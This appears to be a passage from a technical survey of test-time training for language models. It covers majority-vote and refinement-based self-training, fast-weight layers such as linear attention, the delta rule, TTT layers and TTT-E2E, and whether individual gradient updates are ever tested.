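Most questions come with no solved examples. If an outside program can check an answer, the model can train on the result, as in *Learning to Reason from Feedback at Test-Time* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2025). Otherwise, the model can sample many answers and treat the most common one as correct. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a language model this way.

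Suppose the model answers a math question eight times and gets 12 five times and 15 three times. TTRL rewards the majority answer, so each 12 earns 1 and each 15 earns 0. It passes these rewards to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with the rest of its group. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.625, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.48. Each 12 ends up with a score of about +0.77 and each 15 with about −1.29. The update makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to 12 and less likely to repeat the reasoning that led to 15. The calculation would be the same if the true answer were 15.

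TTRL repeats this over all the unlabeled questions in a benchmark and trains a separate copy of the model for each benchmark. The weights carry over from one question to the next, so an error learned from one question can affect the model's answers to others.

The method can help when the majority is right but many individual answers are wrong. If the correct answer is 12, the model in the example is right 62.5 percent of the time, and training can push this towards 100. Measured gains vary. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran TTRL on five math competitions as a baseline for its own method. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.3 points for the 4-billion version and 1.2 points for the 8-billion version.

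*Learning on the Job* (2025) instead picks related practice tasks from an existing collection. This method beat majority voting on most benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. On math, the best results came from using the related tasks first and then majority voting on the target questions. This may be because the first stage makes more of the majority answers correct, although the comparison doesn't test this.

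*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer reinforces itself. The answer earns the reward, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "extinction window" for a stage of training in which the correct answer loses its majority, so the reward starts to discourage it. Two warning signs can be measured without labels: how dominant the leading answer is and how often it has changed in recent steps.

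The vote also discards the margin, so a 5–3 split and an 8–0 result produce the same label, even though the first is much weaker evidence. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the most common answer to a hard question may reflect a systematic bias. In that case, sampling more answers makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

### A second attempt instead of a vote

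Wu and colleagues replace the vote with refinement. In their method, TT-RSI, the model solves a question, then solves it again with its full first solution in the prompt. That solution is labeled "a previous attempt", with no indication of whether it is right. Since the second attempt can correct a step in the first, a good correction can in principle influence training even if most independent answers are wrong.

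The training uses two copies of the model. The teacher T is a frozen copy of the original, and the student M is the copy whose weights change. Let q be the question, a₁ the first solution and a₂ the refined one. The student writes an attempt, and at each word the loss measures the distance D between the two copies' predictions for the next word:

L = D(T(q, a₁), M(q)) + D(T(q, a₂), M(q, a₁)) + D_w(T(q, a₂), M(q))

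The first term trains the student to answer as if it had seen one solution. The second trains it to refine a solution as if it had seen a better one. The third passes the refined solution's guidance directly to the student's first attempt, with more weight on the words where that guidance differs most from a₁'s. As the student changes, it writes new pairs of solutions to learn from. The main experiments used 100 updates per benchmark, with 32 questions per update.

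This only helps if later attempts are better than earlier ones, and Wu and colleagues give a condition for that. Let f be the chance that a refinement fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Repeated refinement raises the starting accuracy A when

f(1 − A) > bA

and accuracy levels off at f/(f + b). For the 4-billion-parameter model on two competitions, f was 3.84 percent and b was 1.96 percent, which puts the ceiling at about 65 percent. The model started at 53.8 percent and reached 63.6 after ten refinements. Telling the model to check and correct the earlier solution lowered the result to 60.4 percent, mainly because it fixed fewer mistakes.

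The training raised first-attempt accuracy by an average of 5.8 points across three model sizes and five competitions. Adding ten refinements at answering time brought the gain to 13.9 points, 4.8 more than the strongest majority-based method achieved with a comparable budget.

Wu and colleagues also examined questions that the original 4-billion-parameter model got wrong by majority vote. They sampled 64 answers to each question in the 2026 AIME, a math competition, and found six such questions.

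| | Original model | TTRL | TT-RSI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all questions | 66.56% | 64.48% | 71.35% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, all questions | 80.00% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Average accuracy, six wrong-majority questions | 5.73% | 4.95% | 12.76% |
| Correct majorities among those six | 0 | 0 | 2 |

TTRL corrected none of the six wrong majority answers. Its overall effect here is too small to judge, because a separate measurement with 12 answers per question put it slightly ahead of the original model. TT-RSI corrected two, but its majority-vote accuracy over the whole competition stayed at 80 percent, so it must have got two questions wrong that the original model's majority had got right. Refinement can correct some wrong majority answers, but it can also replace correct ones, because no step checks that the second solution is better than the first.

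After training on the AIME questions, the TT-RSI model also did better on three other competitions, gaining 2.4 points while the TTRL model lost 0.9. All of this evidence comes from competition mathematics and one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Practice data that the model writes

A model can also write its own practice question and answer. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TT-SI*, applied this to agents that answer requests by calling software tools with the right settings. Their system first compares the model's two most likely actions. If one is clearly more likely than the other, the model acts without training. Otherwise, it writes a similar request and a matching tool call, trains a low-rank adapter on that one example, answers the real request and then resets.

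The made-up answer may be wrong, so the system discards tool calls that are malformed or lack required settings, and chooses the label by agreement among samples. These checks screen the training data but don't test whether the resulting update improves the model.

Across four benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 54.7 to 60.1 percent. On one of them, SealTool, the system adapted to 190 of 294 requests and scored 72.4 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for conventional training on about 13,000 prepared examples. The uncertainty test flagged 96 percent of the requests that the model would have got wrong, but also 53 percent of those it would have got right. The test mainly saves computation, because training on every request scored about a point higher.

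Practice data from a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, raised the four-benchmark average only to 61.1 percent, so for these tasks the quality of the made-up example seems to matter less than having one at all.

A model can write programs to produce practice data whose answers are guaranteed to be correct. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) has a model write Python programs to solve ARC puzzles. A program that fails its puzzle still turns each input grid into some output grid, so it correctly solves a different puzzle with those outputs. The system can therefore train on its failures without rewarding a wrong answer, though the puzzles it learns from may be unlike the ones it has to solve. When the system also learned from the target puzzles, with their answers hidden, it solved another 3 to 5 percent of them. Its best result on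 the public test set was 52 percent.

### Why does this help a model that has already seen so much?

Solved examples give the model information about the task whether it trains on them or reads them in a prompt, but on BIG-Bench Hard, training beat prompting by 7.3 points. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps most when a task follows clear structural rules or differs from what the model has seen before. Matching brackets, for example, improved more than any other task. They call the underlying reason an open question.

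The benefit of training is harder to explain when the model supplies its own answers, since no new information enters. Acikgoz and colleagues adopt an explanation from Huang and colleagues (2025) called sharpening. A model often gives some probability to a correct answer without making it the most likely one. Training on its own preferred outputs concentrates the probability on fewer answers, so an ability that previously appeared only in some samples appears more reliably.

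The TT-SI experiments partly test whether the training mostly brings out answers that the model could already produce. If it does, the gain should shrink when the original model gets more tries, and it did. TT-SI added 5.5 points when the model gave one answer, 3.9 when it took a majority vote over five, and 3.5 when a task counted as solved if any of five answers was correct. The original model solved 65.9 percent of the tasks in at least one of five tries, more than the adapted model solved with a single answer. The remaining gain at five tries is compatible with sharpening, because training may make an answer that was too rare to appear in five samples common enough to appear.

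The AIME results fit the same pattern. TT-RSI raised the average accuracy of single answers by 4.8 points but did not change the accuracy of the majority vote. Neither experiment rules out other explanations, but both suggest that the training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Acikgoz and colleagues note that if the model lacks a fact the task requires, such as a newly introduced medical concept, training on its own outputs will not supply it.

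## How do fast-weight layers learn while reading a sequence?

A fast-weight layer updates its weights as part of the network's ordinary computation, so unlike the methods in the previous section, it needs no separate training job. The weights change as the layer reads tokens (words or fragments of words), and later tokens pass through the changed weights.

### Keys, values and queries

Descriptions of fast-weight layers use terms from self-attention, which many of these layers replace. A network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by each of three learned matrices to produce a key vector k, a value vector v and a query vector q. The key works like an address, the value is the content stored at that address, and the query is the address to look up.

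Attention does the lookup by storing every key and value it has computed. For each new token, it takes the dot product of the query with every stored key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values. The list of keys grows with the text, so each new token needs more comparisons than the last. The thousandth token needs a thousand, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work.

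Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Each value then counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query, and the sum can be rearranged:

v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The term vkᵀ is a grid of numbers in which row i, column j holds the i-th entry of v times the j-th entry of k. The layer can add up these grids as the text arrives, before it has any query, so it needs only one matrix:

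W ← W + vkᵀ

The layer outputs Wq, where W holds the fast weights. The three matrices that produce k, v and q are slow weights. This layer is the simplified attention that Schlag and colleagues matched to Schmidhuber's early design. W takes up the same space after ten tokens as after ten million, and each token takes the same amount of computation to process.

The drawback is that all the associations share the same numbers, so they interfere with one another. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the central failure that later designs try to fix. The rule also adds each new value without checking what W already returns for that key. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that repeated or conflicting associations therefore accumulate instead of being corrected. If a text first pairs a key with (1, 2) and later with (3, 0), W returns their sum, (4, 2),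 which the text never paired with that key.

### The delta rule

The delta rule treats storage as a small prediction problem. Given the key k, the memory should return the value v, and its loss is half the squared distance between what it returns and what it should return:

L(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is (Wk − v)kᵀ, so one gradient step gives the update:

W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

The layer computes Wk, the value that the memory currently returns, subtracts it from v, and writes only this error. If the memory already returns the right value, nothing changes. If the text replaces the value (1, 2) with (3, 0), the layer writes the error, (2, −2), and the memory then returns (3, 0). The layer still reads its output as Wq.

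Each write multiplies the error for its key k by 1 − η‖k‖², where η is the learning rate. If the key has length 1 and η is 1, the error drops to zero. A step is certain to reduce this loss only if η is below 2/‖k‖². *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more general version also has a limit on η.

A small example shows what else a write does. Start with W = 0 and η = 1, and store the value v₁ = (1, 2) under the key k₁ = (1, 0). The error is the whole of v₁, so the memory becomes

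W = [1 0; 2 0]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The memory now returns exactly (1, 2) for k₁.

Next, store v₂ = (0, 1) under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). For this key, W currently returns (0.6, 1.2), so the error is (−0.6, −0.2). Writing it gives

W = [0.64 −0.48; 1.88 −0.16]

The second pair is now stored exactly, because Wk₂ = (0, 1). But the second write also changed Wk₁, the first column of W, to (0.64, 1.88), so the first pair is now stored less accurately.

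| Key | Correct value | Delta rule returns | Linear attention returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | (1, 2) | (0.64, 1.88) | (1, 2.6) |
| k₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 2.2) |

The damage at k₁ equals the error written for k₂ times the dot product of the two keys, which is 0.6 here. If the keys were perpendicular, the dot product would be 0 and the first pair would be unchanged. But a 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular keys, and a long document has many thousands of tokens.

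The second write raised the loss on the first pair from 0 to 0.072 and lowered the loss on the second from 0.2 to 0, so the total fell. If the memory had already held three pairs whose keys all overlapped k₂ as much as k₁ does, the same write would have added 3 × 0.072 = 0.216 to their total loss, more than the 0.2 it removed from the new pair. The layer would have made the write in both cases. It can't compare the totals because it doesn't keep the earlier pairs.

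The matrix [1 −0.75; 2 −0.25] returns both values exactly. Gradient steps would converge to it if the layer went over the two pairs repeatedly, since each further pass removes 64 percent of the remaining error at k₁, but these layers usually read the text only once.

### Linear attention and DeltaNet as two cases

DeltaNet is a layer that updates a matrix memory with the delta rule after every token. Linear attention follows from the same loss if the layer computes every gradient at the starting weights, W = 0, and ignores all its later writes. The memory returns zero at those weights, so the error is always v, and with η = 1 each update adds vkᵀ to the memory. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, use this comparison to distinguish serial updates, which take account of earlier writes (as in DeltaNet), from fixed-base updates, which don't (as in linear attention).

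Linear attention also follows from a different loss, −v·(Wk). Zhang and colleagues show that a gradient step on this loss gives the same additive update from any starting point. The loss keeps falling as the memory's output, Wk, extends further in the direction of v, so it has no minimum and never indicates that a pair is already stored.

### A small network as the memory

A matrix can only represent a linear relationship between keys and values. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced it with a model f that can be any neural network. They called the result a TTT layer. Its inner loss has the same form as before:

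L(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

After the gradient step, the layer returns f(q; W). The layer has two versions: TTT-Linear, which uses a matrix, and TTT-MLP, which uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Both versions also rescale the memory's output and add it to the input.

The inner loop changes only W. The outer loop trains everything else on next-token prediction, including the matrices that produce k, v and q, so it shapes the task that the inner loop trains on. This requires differentiating through the inner loop's updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop also learns W's starting values and an inner-loop learning rate that varies with the token.

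Updating after every token is slow because each gradient has to wait for the previous one. Sun and colleagues therefore processed 16 tokens at a time. They computed all 16 gradients using the weights from the start of the batch, so the hardware could compute them in parallel.

They also built TTT-Linear up from linear attention one change at a time, using models with 125 million parameters. Their improved linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23, as did the TTT layer they had proved equivalent to it. The largest improvement, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from computing fresh gradients every 16 tokens instead of computing the gradients for all 2,048 tokens at the starting weights. The finished layer reached 11.09, partly because of changes to the surrounding network.

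In tests with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, TTT-Linear did about as well as Mamba on texts of 2,000 tokens. Mamba is a recurrent network that reads in order and carries a fixed-size summary. On texts of 32,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP and a transformer with ordinary attention all kept getting better at predicting tokens as they read further, while Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. TTT-MLP used long texts better than TTT-Linear, but moving its larger memory in and out of the processor slowed it down.

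Titans, an architecture by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, also trains a small network as memory during use. *LowRAM* (2026) summarizes it as an update driven by surprise, with adaptive forgetting, alongside attention over a short window. In simplified form, it makes two updates for each token:

S ← βS − η∇L(W)

W ← (1 − α)W + S

The surprise is the gradient ∇L(W), which is large when the memory predicts the value badly. S carries some of it over to later tokens, an effect called momentum. With β at 0.5, a surprising token changes the memory by a full step at once, half a step at the next token, a quarter at the one after that, and so on. The number α sets how much of the old memory fades at each step.

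### Training on the next token

In the designs above, each layer has its own inner loss, and matching keys to values isn't what anyone wants from a language model. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the next-token loss of the whole network instead. During use, their method, TTT-E2E, resembles dynamic evaluation: the model predicts a stretch of text and then takes a gradient step on it. The difference lies in how the model prepares. Ordinary training looks for weights W₀ that predict well as they stand:

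average of ℓₜ(W₀)

TTT-E2E looks for starting weights that predict well after the updates have changed them:

average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and Wₜ₋₁ is the state of the weights when the model predicts that token. For each training text, the outer loop runs the updates as they would run in use, measures the loss on each token, and changes W₀ to lower that loss.

Tandon and colleagues first tested this on a transformer without attention, which predicts each next token from the current one alone. Over 128 tokens, adding updates to a conventionally trained version hardly helped. When the starting weights were trained for the updates, the same network predicted almost as well as one with full attention. In this toy case, gradient steps were useful for storing text only because the outer loop had prepared the weights for them.

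The full method keeps attention over the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a step that changes only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. In a comparison of models with 760 million parameters, attention over the recent tokens alone had a loss of 2.827 nats (natural-logarithm units), and a key-value version had 2.818. Simplifying how the layer reads its memory left the loss at 2.819, and switching the inner loss to next-token loss lowered it to 2.806. Most of the improvement over attention alone therefore came from changing the inner loss.

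The main experiment trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens and tested them on books at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E predicted slightly better than full attention at every length and kept its lead as the text grew. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that also lets old memory fade, fell behind on longer texts. TTT-E2E read a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 graphics processor. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026) reports a 35-fold advantage at 2 million tokens, but this figure measures only speed.

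Some of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention appears before the model updates any weights. It already predicted better during the first 1,000 tokens, when the two models ran the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs weights that suit the whole text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the opening because later updates will adjust them. Near the end of the text, the two methods predicted almost equally well. This suggests that TTT-E2E matches full attention with less computation, rather than making better use of distant text.

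TTT-E2E also loses its speed advantage when training on short texts. At about 8,000 tokens, where most training happens, it trained 3.4 times more slowly than full attention because it has to compute gradients of gradients.

### What the weights fail to keep

TTT-E2E did badly at finding one exact detail. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the text contains an unrelated item, such as a passkey, and the model has to repeat it. The table gives the share of correct answers for the passkey task.

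| Length of text | Full attention | Recent tokens only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

TTT-E2E did no better than a model with the same attention window and no updates (middle column). The success rates are close to the share of the text that the window covers, which is half at 16,000 tokens and one sixteenth at 128,000. This is what we would expect if TTT-E2E finds the passkey when it is still inside the window and almost never recovers it from the weights. Success rates drop just as sharply in two harder versions, where the needle is a number or a long random identifier.

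Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which drops details that look irrelevant. A passkey in the middle of a novel doesn't help predict the next sentence, so a step that lowers next-token loss is unlikely to preserve it. But users often want this kind of detail from a long document, such as one clause in a contract.

### Steps on the model's own output

TTT-E2E keeps learning after the document ends, using its own output as training data. Once the tokens it has generated fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them and continues writing with the new weights.

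The evidence on how well this works is thin. Tandon and colleagues gave each 3-billion-parameter model about 8,000 tokens from a book and had it write another 8,000, enough for about eight batches. They measured how well a separate model, Qwen-3-8B-Base, could predict the generated text. Averaged over 512 passages, it predicted the TTT-E2E text better than the text from full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. But predictable text can also be repetitive or wrong. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of learning from generated text, because it didn't compare the same TTT-E2E model with and without those updates.

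### Updating a matrix the model already has

TTT layers and TTT-E2E both involve expensive training from scratch, at least in the experiments above. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead start from a finished model and leave its attention layers alone. An ordinary transformer already contains MLPs, and they use the last matrix of these MLPs as fast weights. The signal z that enters this matrix serves as the key. For each chunk of text, the model first produces its outputs with the current matrix and then updates it:

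W ← W + η(v₁z₁ᵀ + v₂z₂ᵀ + …)

This is the additive update of linear attention, which does not subtract what the matrix already returns. Its inner loss always falls as the returned vector gets longer.

Feng and colleagues' main change is to build each token's value from the tokens that follow it within the chunk. In most earlier layers, a token's key and value both come from that same token. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. Associating "Marie" with "Curie" helps the model continue the text, but associating "Marie" with itself doesn't. For a simplified transformer, they prove that, under their assumptions, storing the next token raises the score of the correct continuation, while storing the current token leaves it nearly unchanged.

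To test the method, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Base another 35 billion tokens of training, once with the fast weights and once without. On RULER, a benchmark of tasks over long texts, the fast weights raised average accuracy from 74.3 to 78.7 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 percent at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000, from 96.6 to 96.1 percent. At 64,000 tokens, the method also raised accuracy by 2.1 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 2.7 points for Qwen3-14B. These gains are modest, but the baselines received the same extra training, so that training alone doesn't explain them. Because the attention layers stay in place, the model keeps its ability to look up exact details, which TTT-E2E gives up to save computation.

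### Do the key-value versions learn at all?

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reject the usual description of a key-value layer as a memory that learns associations and later retrieves them. They worked mainly with LaCT, which updates a small network in large chunks, and ViTTT, a related design for images. They found three behaviors that a learned memory shouldn't show.

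When Liu and colleagues took more inner steps during use, the inner loss fell, meaning the layer fitted its keys and values better, but the model's predictions got worse. They also trained models from scratch with the sign of the inner update reversed, so that each step made the fit worse. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and image classification barely changed. Using the key in place of the query also left performance about the same, although the query is supposed to determine what the layer looks up.

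Their explanation starts from the last layer of the memory network. If this layer is a plain matrix W, the memory has the form f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for everything before it. Each gradient step then adds a vector g times φ(k)ᵀ to the matrix, and after many steps the output is

(W₀ + g₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + g₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …) φ(q)

This has the same form as linear attention, with φ(k) in place of the key and g in place of the value. On this view, the updates mix features in a way that the outer loop has learned to use, and how well they fit the inner task does not matter.

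Liu and colleagues then removed the extra parts of LaCT one by one, and most of its inner training proved unnecessary. The best version updated only the last matrix and reached a perplexity of 15.93, better than the original's 16.43. Reducing the layer to standard linear attention raised perplexity to 16.80 but let it process about 29 times as many tokens per second.

The reversed-sign experiment is weaker evidence against the memory view than it seems. LaCT and ViTTT both use the inner-product loss, for which moving away from v is the same as moving towards −v. If the slow weights can produce −v as easily as v, retraining can give the same memory with the signs switched, and later layers can switch them back. With squared error, however, a reversed delta-rule step with η = 1 and a key of length 1 doubles the error each time the key-value pair appears. We therefore can't conclude much from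 the experiment about DeltaNet or the original TTT layers.

The query result doesn't rule out retrieval either. A layer that looks up a token's own key can still return what it stored under similar keys earlier in the text. Tandon and colleagues made a similar substitution and also found practically no loss, which they attribute to nearby attention already supplying the local context. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the damage from extra steps to a mismatch between the number of steps used in training and the number used when the network ran. More steps can help in a different design. *GradMem* (2026) stores a context by taking gradient steps on a small set of memory vectors, and extra steps made it better at retrieving key-value pairs than LaCT or TTT-Linear.

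The algebra also covers a wide range of behavior. With squared error, g is η times the difference between v and what the memory already returns, so it depends on every earlier write. For this reason, *Vision-TTT* (2026) describes token-by-token learning as linear attention with "adapted" values. If the earlier parts of the network change, φ also depends on the history. *WAM-TTT* (2026), which uses a small network to adapt a robot-control model, treats the match with linear attention as exact only when the memory is linear.

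Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes linear attention as a regression that the layer fits to the text while reading. By that definition, a TTT layer can be linear attention and still learn. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* calls the temporary-memory picture "incomplete" in its plain-language summary, which is easier to defend than the claim that no memorization takes place.

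Letting each update take account of the earlier ones helped in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where fresher gradients brought the largest gain. Li and colleagues' results for models with 0.5 billion parameters were more complicated. The table shows those models' accuracy on needle tasks, averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Layer | Passkey | Number | Random identifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
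| Small network, ignores earlier writes | 90.85% | 15.80% | 6.95% | 37.87% |
| Small network, accounts for earlier writes | 44.85% | 28.10% | 11.80% | 28.25% |
| DeltaTTT | 91.70% | 51.00% | 8.70% | 50.47% |
| Full attention | 98.60% | 92.60% | 26.05% | 72.42% |

On average, the small network did better when its updates did not depend on what was already in memory, which fits Liu and colleagues' view. But this advantage comes entirely from the passkey task, and the network did worse with such updates on the two harder tasks.

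Li and colleagues suspected that a small network is hard to train in one pass. To check, they fitted a matrix and an MLP to the same keys and values. When the chunks were small, the matrix could reach a lower error after one pass, and the MLP did better only after many passes. DeltaTTT therefore gives each of the network's two matrices its own target and delta rule. This design beat both other versions on average, and freezing the second matrix while the model reads lowered the average from 50.47 to 36.02 percent. Correcting earlier writes seems to help when the inner training works well, although the evidence comes from small models and one family of retrieval tasks.

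### Delta-rule layers in larger models

The simplest of these layers are the most widely adopted. Their memory is a matrix, so hardware can process many tokens at once and still get exactly the same result as updating the memory after each one. Li and colleagues found that at about 32,000 tokens, DeltaNet trained 1.42 times as fast as full attention, while LaCT with serial updates ran at 0.83 times the speed of full attention.

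The clearest large-scale example is Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tandon and colleagues cite it as a test of Gated DeltaNet at scale and as an example of a network that stacks recurrent and attention layers. The attention layers can recover exact details that the recurrent layers' fixed-size memory loses. There is much less large-scale evidence for TTT-MLP and TTT-E2E, since the experiments above stop at 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters.

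## Where does the test go when every update is kept?

In the last section's example, a delta-rule memory damaged its first key-value pair by storing a second, and nothing in the design could have stopped the write. Most test-time training likewise treats each gradient step as a proposal that is always accepted. An ordinary gate accepts a candidate c′ over the current version c if s(c′) > s(c) + m, where s is the score and m is the margin. Setting m to minus infinity gives test-time training, because every candidate then passes.

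| | Propose-test-accept cycle | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| What the system proposes | An edit to a program, a prompt or an agent's code | A gradient step on the fast weights |
| What tests the proposal | A gate that compares the candidate with the current version | Nothing tests the individual step |
| Data for the test | Validation text, benchmark tasks or hidden questions | None beyond the source data |
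| Time of the test | After each proposal, before the system builds on it | Before release, on the method as a whole |
| Can the system refuse a proposal? | Yes | No |
| Can it undo one later? | Yes, by returning to a stored version | Only by a reset, which also discards the useful updates |

The table simplifies both designs a little. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits almost any working agent to its archive, but an agent's score affects how often the system builds on it. Among the test-time methods, EATA trains only on confident predictions and TT-SI discards malformed practice examples. Both checks happen before the gradient step, so they can't show what the step did to the model.

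Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems partly by how closely people oversee them. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall into a middle category, where an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results and decide whether to deploy the system. With test-time training, people decide on deployment once, before any user's updates happen. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed if the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Test-time training usually generates and applies updates without validating them.

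Some testing remains even when the system doesn't decide whether to accept or reject each update. The system computes an inner loss at every step. During training, some methods also use an outer loop to measure whether the updates help. Developers then evaluate the finished system before release.

### What the inner loss can show

A gate that compared the inner loss before and after each step would reject almost no updates, because a short gradient step lowers that loss by construction. A useful gate would have to measure the loss on other data.

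Let g be the gradient of the inner loss on the source data, and let h be the gradient of the loss on some other data, both computed at the current weights. The update moves the weights by −ηg. If the step is short, the two losses change by approximately

source loss: −η g·g

other loss: −η g·h

The product g·g is the squared length of g, so the source loss falls unless g is zero. The product g·h can be positive or negative, depending on whether the two gradients point in similar or opposing directions.

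Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, a source gradient of (1, 2) and another gradient of (2, −2). The update from the source gradient subtracts 0.1 from the first weight and 0.2 from the second.

| | Effect of changing the first weight | Effect of changing the second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source loss | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Other loss | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Changing the first weight lowers the loss on both kinds of data. Changing the second lowers the source loss but raises the other loss by more than the first change lowered it. A lower learning rate doesn't solve this. At 0.01, the source loss falls by 0.05 and the other loss still rises by 0.02. To avoid the harm, the system would have to move in a different direction or skip the update, and deciding to do either requires some information about h. Luo and colleagues found that, in language models, this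 product ranks updates fairly well by how much they harm the prediction of other text.

The approximation ignores curvature, which is the change in the gradients along the step. This matters when the step is long, as it was in the delta-rule example. Before the second write, the memory returned the first pair exactly, so the loss on that pair and its gradient were both zero. The formula therefore predicts no change, but the loss rose to 0.072. For the second pair, the formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.4, although it was only 0.2 before the write. If a model already does something perfectly, an update can't improve that ability but can damage it, and the formula can't predict the damage because the gradient is zero.

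### When lowering one loss lowers another

Sun and colleagues proved a version of this argument for their image classifier. The source loss is its rotation loss, and the other loss is the error in naming the object, which they call the main task. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The main-task loss is convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points.
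- The main-task loss is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move.
- Neither loss ever has a gradient longer than some number G.

If g·h is greater than a positive number ε, then a single step with learning rate η = ε/(βG²) lowers the main-task loss on that picture. The main step of the proof is an inequality that follows from smoothness:

new loss ≤ old loss − η g·h + ½βη²(g·g)

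The second term on the right is the gain from agreement between the gradients, and the third is the most that curvature can reduce this gain. Because the second term is proportional to η and the third to η², a small enough step always lowers the loss. With the theorem's learning rate, the loss falls by at least ε²/(2βG²).

The inequality guarantees an improvement only if the learning rate η is below 2(g·h)/(β g·g). If g is (1, 2), h is (1, 0) and β is 10, the limit is 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.1, the inequality allows the main-task loss to rise by up to 0.15, even though g·h is positive.

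The theorem doesn't need convexity for a single step, so the non-convex loss of a deep network doesn't rule it out. Sun and colleagues use convexity in their proof, but the inequality above gives the result from smoothness alone.

The other assumptions are harder to satisfy in a deep network, where there may be no single β and G that hold for every setting of the weights. Smoothness only has to hold along the step, but designers don't know the right β there and choose the learning rate by experiment. Sun and colleagues used 0.001, the rate from the end of ordinary training. Their standard version also takes ten steps, and agreement at the first doesn't guarantee agreement at the tenth, because the gradients change after each step.

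The most serious problem is that computing h requires the correct answer. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network in which two branches take the same features as input and each predicts one number. The gradients agree if, for example, both predictions are too low and both branches use the features similarly. A single step of the right length would then reduce the main-task loss to zero, but the formula for that length contains the correct answer. The theorem gives a condition under which an update would help, but the system can't check that condition during use.

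Researchers can check the gradients' agreement afterwards on labeled test data. Across Sun and colleagues' 75 test sets (15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity), the average gradient product correlated with the improvement from test-time training, at 0.93 with resets and 0.89 in the online version. This is good evidence that agreement helps explain where the method works. However, heavier damage may lengthen both gradients and also leave more room for improvement, which would raise the correlation by itself.

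Each of these figures also averages over a whole test set. On every damaged version of CIFAR-10, the method with resets beat the fixed model that had trained on both tasks, and the online method never did worse than that model by more than 0.2 percentage points. These results are strong, but they don't show that each update helped. If accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent on 100 pictures, the updates may have corrected two answers, or they may have corrected ten and made eight right answers wrong.

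### The outer loop as a test of the rule

Sun and colleagues' classifier trains on both tasks before release, but this training never simulates the test-time updates. Tent, dynamic evaluation and the adapters for ARC puzzles don't simulate them either. TTT layers and TTT-E2E simulate the updates during training, so their outer loop tests the update rule many times before anyone uses the model.

The outer loop also adjusts the starting weights. To see what this can achieve, consider a text with two chunks. The model takes a step on the first chunk, whose loss is ℓ₁, and then predicts the second, whose loss is ℓ₂:

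ℓ₂(W₀ − η∇ℓ₁(W₀)) ≈ ℓ₂(W₀) − η ∇ℓ₁(W₀)·∇ℓ₂(W₀)

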